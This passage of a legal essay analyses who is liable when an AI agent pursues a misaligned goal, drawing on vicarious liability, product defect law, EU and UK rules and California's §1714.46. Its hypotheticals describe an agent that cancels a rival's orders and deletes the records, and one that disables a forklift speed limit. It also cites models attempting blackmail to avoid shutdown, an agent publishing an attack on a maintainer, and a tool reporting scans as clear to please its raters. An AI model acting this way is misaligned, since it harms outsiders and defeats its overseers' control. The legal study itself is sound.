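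Lord Reed reconciled the two cases in *Morrison* by explaining that courts apply a tailored version of the test to sexual abuse, emphasising the employee's abuse of authority the employer had given him over the victims. By analogy, a company whose AI tutor or companion turned against the children it was supposed to help would be closer to Hesley Hall than to Morrisons, whatever the system's goal was. The distributor never had its rival in its care, so *Lister* is weaker authority against the distributor.

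American courts often start from § 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that section, an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to benefit the employer in any way.

The official illustrations show how quickly an employee can go from doing his job to acting for his own ends. A restaurant is liable if a manager dealing with a complaint slams his fist into a stack of trays and one hits the customer, but not if he follows the customer into the car park and assaults him over a personal insult.

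The Maine Supreme Judicial Court decided a real dispute of this kind in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024). A McDonald's worker in Portland had refused a customer a cup of ice at the drive-through window, then shouted a racial slur at her and her companion in the car park. The court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable under the state's human rights law. The owner had trained its staff on a zero-tolerance policy, had received no earlier complaints about the man, and dismissed him within a week. But the court added that an employer's failure to enforce a "nominal policy" could support a claim. The distributor's written rule against interfering with other firms' orders looks fairly nominal, since nothing stopped the agent from breaking it.

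### The owner's argument at its strongest

The owner needs different facts to rely fully on *Morrison*. Suppose shortages have already fallen to 1%, the distributor's warehouse is full, and the surplus stock is costing it money. The agent keeps cancelling the rival's orders anyway and deletes the records. Suppose also that the distributor had tested the agent, limited its access and checked its work.

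The distributor's lawyer could argue that the agent acted as Skelton did. It received access for a legitimate task, used it for something else, concealed this and damaged the business it worked for. The Supreme Court refused to make a careful employer pay in his case, although the employer had given him the data and 9,263 people had little hope of compensation from a man in prison. If the distributor would owe nothing for a spiteful human buyer, it is hard to see why it should owe anything for software that it could not interview and whose training it did not control.

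This is a serious argument. The usual reply, that a victim can sue a rogue employee but not a rogue AI, only partly answers it, because the legal right to sue Skelton was worth very little in practice. Lord Nicholls had already described such a remedy as "of doubtful value".

A better reply is that the reason for excusing employers applies less to an AI's owner. According to a comment to § 7.07, an employer cannot effectively control intentional misconduct that is distinct from the assigned work. Such misconduct may owe as much to other "circumstances in an errant employee's life more generally" as to the job. Skelton had a home, a phone he had bought himself and a temperament that Morrisons had not created. An AI agent has no life outside work, and its owner helps to shape its aims. The owner can also log everything it does and withdraw its permissions in seconds, which no employer can do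 with a person.

The reply has limits, because the distributor had no more influence over the developer's training of the AI than Morrisons had over Skelton's upbringing. If the AI's goal came entirely from that training, the comparison with a rogue employee is quite good.

### No employee, no frolic

The comparison between a misaligned AI and an employee who acts for his own ends probably doesn't arise in English law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. An AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so on this reasoning nobody can be vicariously liable for it.

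The UK Supreme Court's December 2025 decision in *X v Lord Advocate* supports the Taskforce, because the judges treated a tort by the servant or agent as a prerequisite for vicarious liability. The claimant wanted the Scottish Government held liable for the conduct of a sheriff, a type of judge. She lost because the sheriff's relationship with the government was not akin to employment, since the government can tell a sheriff "neither what to do nor how to do it". A distributor can tell its AI purchasing agent both, so in terms of control the agent is much more like an employee than a judge is. But the agent still can't commit the tort that vicarious liability requires.

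Stevens (2025), an Oxford law professor commenting on the case, rejects the premise that an employer is liable only if the employee is. He points to the old rule that a wife could not sue her husband in tort. This immunity was personal to the husband, so his employer could still be liable if he injured her while driving for work. An AI's lack of legal personality is different, because the husband had broken a duty to his wife to drive carefully, whereas an AI has no duties to break. A court would therefore have to go well beyond Stevens's example to make an owner vicariously liable for software.

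The formal American position is similar. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, to which both consent.

The frolic rule only limits vicarious liability, so it does not help the distributor if the rival cannot bring a vicarious claim. In that case, the rival will be suing over the distributor's own carelessness, and the agent's motives are no defense. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions did not help the airline either.

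The Taskforce's view still benefits owners considerably. The table compares a human buyer with an AI agent under English law as the Taskforce understands it.

| Who cancelled the rival's orders, and why | Is the distributor vicariously liable? | Can it be liable for its own negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A human buyer, to meet the 2% target | Probably | Yes |
| A human buyer, out of a private grudge | Probably not | Yes |
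| The AI agent, to meet the 2% target | No | Yes |
| The AI agent, for a goal of its own | No | Yes |

On the original facts, a distributor that replaced its buyer with an AI agent avoids the strict liability it would have had for a human buyer's acts. The rival is worse off because of a staffing decision it knew nothing about. A legislature could close this gap by making businesses liable for their AI systems as they are for their employees, but it would then have to decide whether to include an exception for frolics.

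A company can still be vicariously liable for the people who work around its AI agent. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* notes that an organisation can be vicariously liable if an employee is negligent in using an AI tool. A stock clerk is a person who can commit a tort, and filing is part of the job. If the clerk carelessly saved the rival's login in the shared folder, the rival could sue the distributor for that negligence without mentioning the agent's goals, provided the clerk owed the rival a duty of care.

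### Duties that an owner cannot hand over

Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a party even when it gives the work to somebody else. The Taskforce's consultation draft did not discuss these duties, according to Mills & Reeve, but the final statement does. Mandagere lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty in treating patients, and the duty of those whose operations on a highway endanger its users.

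The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. Diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) draws the same conclusion for clinical negligence claims. Mishcon de Reya adds that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if allowing the use of AI was not negligent. It may then seek a contribution from whoever was at fault, such as the developer.

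A misaligned goal would not excuse the hospital trust from liability. If its AI tool had learned to report scans as clear because the people rating it preferred that result, the trust would still have failed to give the patient the good care it promised.

The distributor's rival cannot use this route because it is not in the distributor's care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a pupil injured during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor, the Supreme Court confined this sort of duty largely to defendants who had taken vulnerable or dependent people into their care.

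### Using the analogy anyway

Several scholars find it useful to compare an AI to an employee, even though it is not one. Anat Lior, an American law professor, argued in 2020 that courts should apply *respondeat superior*, the American term for an employer's vicarious liability, by analogy. The AI would count as an agent, and the person or firm behind it would be strictly liable as the principal. Lior's argument does not require the AI to be a legal person, because the analogy is meant to find a human who will pay.

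Anyone who applies the employer's rule to AI must also decide whether to keep its frolic exception. If the exception is kept, owners could again use the misaligned-goal defence in the cases where the AI behaved most strangely. If it is dropped, owners would be liable more often than employers are. Dropping it seems easier to justify, since the exception rests partly on the employee's private life and on the victim's right to sue him, and an AI has no private life and cannot be sued. Lior's later work also weakens the defence. In a 2024 article cited by Yao, Lior argues that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular ones are not. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can be used to divide the blame between several defendants.

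Yao is the scholar who comes closest to giving the owner a frolic defence. He would have a court examine the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions of the agent's log:

- Had a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

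If the harmful step is connected to the objective, the agent has merely chosen an unauthorised means. If it is not, or if the agent has adopted a new final aim that nobody approved, the agent is on what Yao calls a "computational frolic". The user's liability then "detaches", and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. On the original facts, the purchasing agent was not on a frolic, because cancelling the rival's orders served the 2% target. It might have been on a frolic once shortages had fallen to 1%.

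An incident from February 2026 shows how an agent can move from ordinary delegation towards drift. A software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to other users and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao treats the original assignment as ordinary delegation and the attack as a shift towards drift. How much the operator owes depends on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs.

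Under Yao's scheme, an ordinary user escapes vicarious liability whether or not the agent stays on task. Even when it does, he compares it to an independent contractor, for whose methods a client is generally not liable. A business probably would not get the same protection, because Yao would place responsibility on the "developer or deployer" that left the agent's powers unconstrained, and the distributor chose what its agent could open and cancel. His claim that a user's liability detaches "completely" also goes further than the law on employees, under which a frolic releases an employer from vicarious liability but not from liability for its own mistakes.

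Arbel and colleagues take the AI's purposes more literally than Yao does, and draw a different conclusion. They describe AIs as distinct actors that make decisions nobody reviews, since people delegate to them precisely to avoid reviewing each decision. They also say that AIs pursue different goals from their makers and users, and cite an experiment in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues expect that when harm serves a capable agent's goals, the agent will do it without telling any human, so they argue that holding humans liable will not deter enough of this harm.

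They propose making the AI pay as well, through an "algorithmic corporation" whose money and computing power a court could take away. That should matter to any AI that needs those resources to reach its goals. The corporation's human owners could still be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. When an AI goes on a frolic, the victim could sue the corporation, so excusing the owner would cost the victim less, provided that the corporation had enough money. Until a legislature creates such corporations, the victim can sue only the developer if the owner is excused.

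### Careless hiring and supervision

Even when an employee is on a frolic, acting for his own ends and outside his job, the employer can be sued for its own negligence in hiring him, trusting him with the access he had, or leaving him unsupervised. His motives are no defence to that claim.

*Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004) shows that an employer can avoid vicarious liability and still be liable for its own negligence. A police officer abandoned his post, travelled to another island and, in a jealous rage, fired his service revolver in a bar where his partner worked, wounding a bystander. The Privy Council held that the government was not vicariously liable, because the officer had put his police duties aside to pursue a personal vendetta. But the government was still liable because the police had negligently given him access to the gun when they had reason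 to know he was unstable.

An American court reached a similar result in *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983). The owners of a block of flats in Minnesota hired a manager without adequately checking his background, which included a conviction for armed robbery, and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's flat and rape her. The crime did not serve the owners' purposes, but the court held them liable for hiring him carelessly.

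The revolver and the passkey resemble the login in the shared folder because in each case the defendant's mistake was to let somebody or something have dangerous access without good reason to trust it. For an AI agent, a background check would mainly mean reading the developer's test results and trying the system on harmless tasks. In the published-tests variant, the distributor resembles an employer that had the employee's criminal record in its files. Supervision would mean checking the log and requiring approval for cancellations. An owner that kept the agent running after an earlier incident could face a claim for careless retention.

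English lawyers are already considering such claims. Mandagere reports that a court may ask whether a defendant took reasonable steps to select a model. Mandagere also reports that the Taskforce lists poor due diligence, inadequate testing and lack of oversight among the ways a lawyer using AI could be negligent. A commentary on i-law suggests that a patient might sue a hospital for carelessly choosing its AI provider. It calls this "the claim of last resort" because the patient would need the supplier's evidence and the hospital's oversight and audit data. The rival would face the same difficulty because the distributor and the developer hold nearly all the relevant records.

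The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. The trial judge in *Morrison* found that the company had no organised system for making sure staff deleted such data from their computers, but concluded that this failing had not caused Skelton's leak. Similarly, if the developer's test results contained nothing alarming, the distributor's failure to read them would not make it liable for what the agent did.

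## Is a misaligned goal a product defect, and does that help the owner?

Unlike a horse or an employee, an AI agent has a manufacturer, so its owner can argue that a misaligned goal is a product defect and that the developer should pay. Even if the developer is liable, the owner may be liable too. An injured person can often sue both, and the case against the owner depends on what the owner did.

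Product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property. The parts distributor's rival lost only money, so it usually couldn't use this law. Suppose the distributor also lets its agent run the driverless forklifts in its warehouse, and the developer sells the agent for this use. To fill the shelves faster and keep shortages below 2%, the agent breaks a written rule by turning off the forklifts' speed limit. A forklift hits a visiting delivery driver, causing $200,000 of harm.

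### American tests for a defect

In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes. Courts disagree about whether software sold on its own is a product. If the agent counts as a product, the driver's lawyers would probably start with the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

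A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the seller took every possible care. The driver could argue that a misaligned goal is such a departure because nobody intended it. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and the driver could present one as the intended design. But the standard example of a manufacturing defect is the occasional bottle that leaves the factory with a crack, whereas every copy of a model has the same parameters. The developer would reply that the trained model is the design, and would probably win the point. Otherwise, any design that disappointed its designers would count as a manufacturing error.

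To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the driver must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. It would be enough to propose ordinary software, outside the model, that blocks any change to a safety setting until a person approves it. The driver doesn't have to explain how to train a model without misaligned goals. If this check would cost each customer $300 a year and delay one delivery in a thousand, the developer would struggle to justify leaving it out. If the only safer design were an agent too limited to run a warehouse, the developer would have a good defense.

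California law is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court limited the consumer test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The developer would argue that few people have such experience of AI agents, and the driver would answer that everybody knows a forklift should not speed towards a pedestrian.

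None of these design tests requires a court to decide what goal the agent had. A forklift that speeds because of a typo in its code is as dangerous as one that speeds because of a misaligned goal. And a misaligned goal that only makes the agent's emails too long is not a safety defect.

Sellers must also give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks. If the developer told its customers that the agent sometimes overrides safety settings to meet targets, the warning would help the developer and hurt the distributor, which would have to explain why it kept using the agent. But the driver would not have seen the warning. Under an official comment to the Restatement, a warning is generally no substitute for a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

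### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, whether or not the software is part of a machine, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The delivery driver could claim under these rules, but the rival could not.

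Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product's release. This matters for an agent that keeps memories between jobs, because it might develop a dangerous aim months after the owner installs it. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Recitals only guide interpretation, but this one comes close to ruling out a developer's misaligned-goal argument.

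A claimant may not need to prove that the particular copy was faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect. The court was applying the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, and it stressed how vulnerable the patients were. That reasoning fits an office agent less well, but published tests showing that a model overrides safety settings would support a similar argument about every copy that runs machinery.

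Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A developer might use this exemption to blame a goal on the owner's later instructions. However, the exemption does not apply if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers therefore gains little from proving that the goal emerged after the sale. A developer whose customers download the model and run it themselves has a better chance, provided it can no longer update their copies.

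The developer cannot reduce what it owes the driver by blaming the distributor either. Under article 13, its liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Even if the distributor was careless to let the agent change the speed limit, and a court finds the two firms equally to blame, the driver can still recover the full $200,000 from the developer. The same rule applies if an outsider planted the instruction to turn off the limit, as long as the agent's tendency to follow strangers' instructions was itself a defect. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award.

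Article 13 limits the excuses a developer can raise against a victim, but it doesn't shield the owner. The directive leaves other claims under national law in place, so the driver can still sue the distributor for negligence.

An owner can also become a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a distributor that built its own agent around a licensed model would be strictly liable for defects in it. The same is true of a distributor that "substantially modifies" another developer's agent outside that developer's control and then puts it into service. For example, if the developer had sold the agent only for purchasing and had never considered forklifts in its risk assessment, a distributor that connected the agent to forklifts would have changed its purpose and created a new hazard.

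In that situation, the origin of the misaligned goal could help the distributor. Article 11 exempts a modifier that proves the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. If the goal came entirely from the developer's training and the distributor had only added a connection to the forklifts, the distributor could argue that the defect was in the model, which it had not changed. The driver would reply that the dangerous part was the connection. An owner that had retrained the model on its own data could hardly use the exemption. An owner that succeeded would escape only strict liability under the directive and would still have to defend a negligence claim.

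### Could "alignment is unsolved" be a defence?

Article 11 also exempts a developer that can prove the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is called the state-of-knowledge or development-risk defence. A developer might argue that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so nobody could have discovered the misaligned goal.

The defence, though, concerns whether a defect could be discovered. If tests show that an agent overrides safety settings, the developer has discovered the defect, even if no known training method fixes it. The developer can still add an approval step or stop selling the agent for use with forklifts.

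The defence also sets a high standard of knowledge. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what is usual in the industry. The court's adviser gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer might not be able to find. By that reasoning, a testing method that another AI company kept secret probably would not count, but a published one would, even if the developer had never read about it.

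Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known type of defect that cannot be found in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence when a patient caught HIV from donated blood, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation.

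On the English and German approach, a developer who argues that alignment is unsolved seems to undermine its own defence, because it admits that it knew training could produce misaligned goals and sold the product anyway. This approach is more persuasive, because the defence exists to encourage innovation despite risks that nobody could know about. It would be odd if the defence made victims bear a risk that the manufacturer knew about and accepted.

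A developer could still argue that "some models acquire some unintended goals" is much vaguer than "some blood carries hepatitis". The defence might well succeed if a model had a type of goal that nobody had described and passed every published test. It would not cover an agent that breaks a rule to meet a numerical target, because researchers have described that behaviour many times. The directive also takes account of knowledge available while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its agent may have to show that the defect remained undiscoverable after the sale.

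The defence will not be available everywhere. Article 18 lets countries keep existing rules that exclude it, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the 1985 directive. Countries may also introduce new exclusions for specific product categories if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could try to exclude the defence for AI agents that control machinery.

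### The narrower British position

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability for defective products, but mostly physical ones. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the Act will generally cover AI only when it forms part of a physical product. The delivery driver could therefore sue under the Act if the agent came built into the forklift, but would probably have to prove that somebody was negligent if the distributor had downloaded the same agent and connected it to the forklift.

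The driver's rights arguably should not depend on this. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Its *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems however the customer receives them. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off. According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, the new EU directive is due to apply in Northern Ireland.

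The Commission would keep the Act's existing defences, with updates for digital products. The British state-of-knowledge defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect", which sounds easier to satisfy than the European wording. In 1997 the European Court of Justice declined to find a conflict between the two, because British courts had not interpreted the British wording more leniently.

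Until Parliament acts, many claims against developers will be in negligence, and a developer's duty of care will depend on its place in the supply chain. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty if it should have known the tool would make harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. A company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. Developers that have issued updates to fix risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty.

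### Hidden faults and careful owners

Proving a defect does not settle whether the owner took reasonable care. English courts have often considered this question when a machine or tool had a fault its owner could not see.

In *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons*, which the House of Lords decided in 1969, a lorry's brakes failed on a hill and the lorry killed a man. Brake fluid had escaped through a hole in a corroded pipe. Nobody could see the corrosion without removing the pipe, which neither the manufacturer nor the government advised owners to do. The owners had maintained the lorry regularly and checked the visible parts.

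The owners still lost, by three votes to two. Lord Pearson explained that the claimant always has the formal burden of proving negligence, but if the facts suggest negligence, the defendants will lose unless their evidence is "adequate to displace the prima facie inference". The owners had not established the lorry's history. If it had carried corrosive chemicals, for example, an ordinary inspection might not have been enough.

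That gap in the evidence also matters for an AI owner. The equivalent of the lorry's loads is everything that could have influenced the agent, including its targets, instructions, memories and permissions. A distributor that proves only that it bought a respected model and installed the updates has proved about as much as the lorry's owners did.

The owner of an AI system has one argument that was not open to lorry owners whose brakes failed. Brakes rarely fail on well-maintained lorries, so a failure suggests carelessness. If AI agents sometimes misbehave even when their owners are careful, the misbehaviour alone is weak evidence of negligence. But an owner that makes this argument admits that misbehaviour was foreseeable, and the court will want to know what the owner did about the risk.

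A product's history also matters. In *Pearce v. Round Oak Steel Works Ltd* (1969), part of a second-hand machine fell because of a hidden flaw and injured a worker. The employer offered no evidence of the care it had taken when buying the machine, and it lost. A business that downloads a model modified by strangers would need to explain what it found out about their changes.

Owners also need to preserve evidence. In the Jamaica Court of Appeal's *Reid (Roy) v. Forest Industries Development Co. Ltd* (1998), a mechanic was driving his employer's truck when it began to vibrate violently and crashed, breaking both his legs. The employer dismantled the truck and called only its chief accountant as a witness at trial. The court held that the employer had failed to answer the inference of negligence and had deprived itself of the means to do so. An owner that deletes an agent after an accident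 could face the same difficulty.

The best precedent for owners is *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959). A maintenance fitter was hammering a drift, a type of metal bar, when a piece flew off into his eye. The manufacturer had carelessly made the steel too hard. The employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and no reasonable employer would have tested it for this fault. The House of Lords unanimously held that the employer was not liable. Viscount Simonds thought that otherwise anyone who supplied an employee with tools would risk liability, however careful they were.

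Anderson (1960) complained in *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*, a *Sydney Law Review* article about the case, that the judges had left an arbitrary line. An employer that bought a drift from a manufacturer's stock would not be liable for the manufacturer's negligence, but one that had a drift made to order might be. A similar problem could arise with AI if a court excused an owner that rented a standard agent but not one that paid the same developer to customise it. A more sensible test would be whether the customer had any influence over the part that went wrong.

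Parliament reversed the result for injured employees. Under the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, if an employee is injured by a defect in equipment the employer provided, and a third party was wholly or partly at fault, the law treats the injury as also due to the employer's negligence. The employer cannot contract out of this liability, but it can seek reimbursement from whoever was at fault.

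Suppose the forklift had hit one of the distributor's own warehouse workers. If the developer had trained or tested the agent carelessly, the distributor would be liable to the worker even if the distributor had done everything right. But the worker would have to persuade the court that the agent was "equipment", which the Act defines to include plant, machinery and vehicles. That would be easier for an agent built into a forklift than for one in a browser. St John's Chambers' *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* describes a recent claim that failed because the judge found that a loose door handle was not equipment, and because the claimant had not proved that a third party was to blame for it. Likewise, the warehouse worker may get nothing under the Act if neither firm was negligent.

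Neither the delivery driver nor the rival is the distributor's employee, so the 1969 Act would not help them. An owner that bought carefully and could not have discovered the fault can still rely on *Davie* against outsiders. But an AI agent is more like a lorry than a steel bar, because it changes with use and needs regular inspection.

### What the owner would have to show

The owner would first need to show that, when choosing the system, it checked whether the agent was suitable for running forklifts, read the developer's test results and asked about known failures. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects professionals to make such checks, particularly if a system is new or its provider is untested. A court could expect the same of a business that lets AI control heavy machinery.

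The owner would also need to have tested the agent under realistic conditions. A demonstration with full shelves would prove little about an agent that misbehaves when stock runs short. The distributor could have simulated a shortage, given the agent access to a dummy speed setting and checked whether it obeyed the rule. The distributor should have repeated the test after any update that might change the agent's behaviour.

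A missed test counts against the owner only if it would have revealed the problem. In the High Court case *Andrew Carr v Brands Transport Limited* (2022), a man fell from a car transporter when a corroded safety rail gave way. A required inspection was more than five months overdue, and the judge found that it would have identified the corrosion and prevented the accident. If a model behaves well whenever anyone tests it, its owner can reasonably argue that one more test would not have prevented the harm.

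A failure to supervise is harder to excuse, because supervision doesn't depend on finding the goal in advance. The distributor would need to show that it limited the agent's permissions, checked its logs and responded to early signs of trouble. It would also have to explain why the agent was allowed to change the speed limit. Even if the misaligned goal was hidden, the distributor could see that permission in the settings, just as it could see the login in the shared folder in the original example.

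### Recovering the money from the developer

An owner that has to pay the victim may be able to pass on some or all of the cost. In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a party that is liable for damage claim a contribution from another party liable for the same damage. The court sets the contribution at what it finds just and equitable, and can order full reimbursement. If the distributor paid the driver $200,000 and the court held the developer 70% responsible, the distributor would recover $140,000 from the developer.

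The victim does not have to wait while the firms argue. Fenwick Elliott's *Sutton and East Surrey Water plc v Monarch Chemicals Ltd* describes a claim over a cloud of chlorine gas at a water company's plant. In April 2026 Monarch agreed to pay the water company about £5.6 million. The trial began about ten days later and dealt only with whether another firm, Muztrans, should contribute.

However, an owner can claim a contribution only if the developer was also liable to the victim. The distributor could therefore have to pay all of the rival's $400,000 loss, because product liability law does not cover that loss and the developer may not have owed the rival a duty of care. If the distributor is liable because it left a login exposed, it might also want to prove that nobody could have detected the goal. But that evidence would help the developer show that it was not negligent and so owes no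 contribution.

An indemnity, which is a contractual promise to reimburse the other party for certain losses, avoids this difficulty because it can apply even if the developer owes the victim nothing. An owner would do better to ask for an indemnity that covers any harm the agent causes by acting against a written instruction. If the indemnity instead depended on proving a "misaligned goal", the parties could argue for years about what the agent was pursuing.

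A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get such a promise. If the distributor rents the agent for $500 a month and the contract limits the developer's total liability to a year's fees, the distributor could recover only $6,000 of the $200,000 it paid the driver. A&O Shearman says firms that build applications on other companies' models are in the "squeezed middle", because they may owe customers more than they can recover from suppliers. CMS's *UKJT consultation* therefore advises businesses to align their indemnities and liability limits along the whole supply chain.

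The EU directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but it mostly leaves businesses free to divide the cost among themselves. Under a special rule for small software companies, if one supplies a component and the manufacturer of the finished product agrees to waive its right of recourse, the manufacturer cannot later recover from the supplier.

Contribution and indemnity are worth only as much as the developer can pay. If the developer is bankrupt, an English court can still make the distributor pay the driver in full, as long as the distributor is itself liable. Some American states would instead limit the distributor's liability to its share of the blame, so the driver would bear the rest of the loss.

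## Have legislatures and courts already rejected the defence?

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Courts in most other places would have to adapt rules about animals, employees or products to judge an owner's argument about its AI's goals.

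So if the rival sued under Californian law, neither the parts distributor nor the developer could argue that the purchasing agent had made its own decision and was the real cause of the $400,000 loss. But subsection (c) preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and an owner could make many of its arguments about a misaligned goal under those headings.

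### Does the ban cover goals that nobody intended?

An owner might try to avoid the ban by distinguishing autonomy from misalignment. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis written before the final vote, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that businesses should not escape liability by blaming the "intended autonomy of their own machine". The distributor intended its agent to work without supervision but not to sabotage a competitor, so it could argue that the legislature only meant to stop firms from blaming autonomy they had intended.

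The section's wording gives this argument little support. Subsection (b) does not mention intention. The definition of AI in subsection (a) covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system can qualify even if nobody spelled out its aim. An agent that pursues its own goal is also a very clear example of a system acting autonomously.

### What the amendments of September 2025 preserved

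The Assembly passed AB 316, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025. TechNet, which represents technology executives, feared that the bill would create strict liability because it "eliminates key arguments regarding foreseeability, design diligence, and user error". In a joint letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation or to somebody else's fault.

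Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 resolved most of that concern. Subsection (c) now lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The drafting is a little odd, because the plaintiff normally has to prove causation and foreseeability, so they are not affirmative defences. Nothing else in the section suggests that the legislature moved the burden of proof onto defendants, so the wording should not be read that way.

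The Assembly's analysis creates a more serious difficulty, because its staff expected defendants to argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably" and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the same document's summary of the amended bill lists foreseeability among the issues on which a defendant may still present evidence. Californian courts follow a statute's words if they are clear and consult such background material only if they are not. Subsection (c) explicitly mentions foreseeability, so the distributor should still be able to argue that no reasonable firm would have expected harm of this kind.

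The forbidden argument, that the agent is the responsible party, may rely on the same evidence as the permitted argument about what the distributor could have known. California judges can admit evidence for one purpose and instruct jurors not to use it for another, so jurors might hear a great deal about the agent's misaligned goal and then have to ignore it when deciding who caused the loss.

The table sorts the arguments that the distributor might make. No appellate court has interpreted the section, so some of the answers are predictions.

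| The distributor's argument | Does § 1714.46 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The agent made its own decision, so the distributor did not cause the loss | Yes |
| The agent's hidden goal was an outside event, like a flood | Almost certainly, because this is the same argument under another name |
| The distributor chose, tested and supervised the agent carefully | No |
| No reasonable firm would have foreseen this kind of harm | Probably not |
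| The agent would have got around an approval step anyway | Probably not |
| The developer concealed bad test results | No |
| An outsider planted the instruction | No |

The argument about the approval step is the hardest to classify. It concerns causation, which subsection (c) preserves, but it succeeds only if the agent was so set on its goal that the step would have failed. A court should probably allow it, because causation is part of the rival's own case. But the argument is risky for the distributor. If no precaution could have stopped the agent, the rival can say that a reasonable firm would not have given it access to anything important.

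### How much difference the section makes

TechNet's fear of strict liability looks exaggerated. The Assembly's staff applied the bill to an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., which sells navigation software for driverless cars. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety procedures and does not properly test how its software responds to construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The staff concluded that the pedestrian would win if XYZ's "design or testing flaws are shown", regardless of what the AI "decided".

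So the pedestrian still has to prove a flaw. Suppose XYZ had run every recommended test, and the software had passed because its dangerous tendency appeared only in conditions nobody had thought to simulate. Subsection (b) would prevent XYZ from blaming the software, but XYZ would not have been careless, so the pedestrian would need to rely on product liability.

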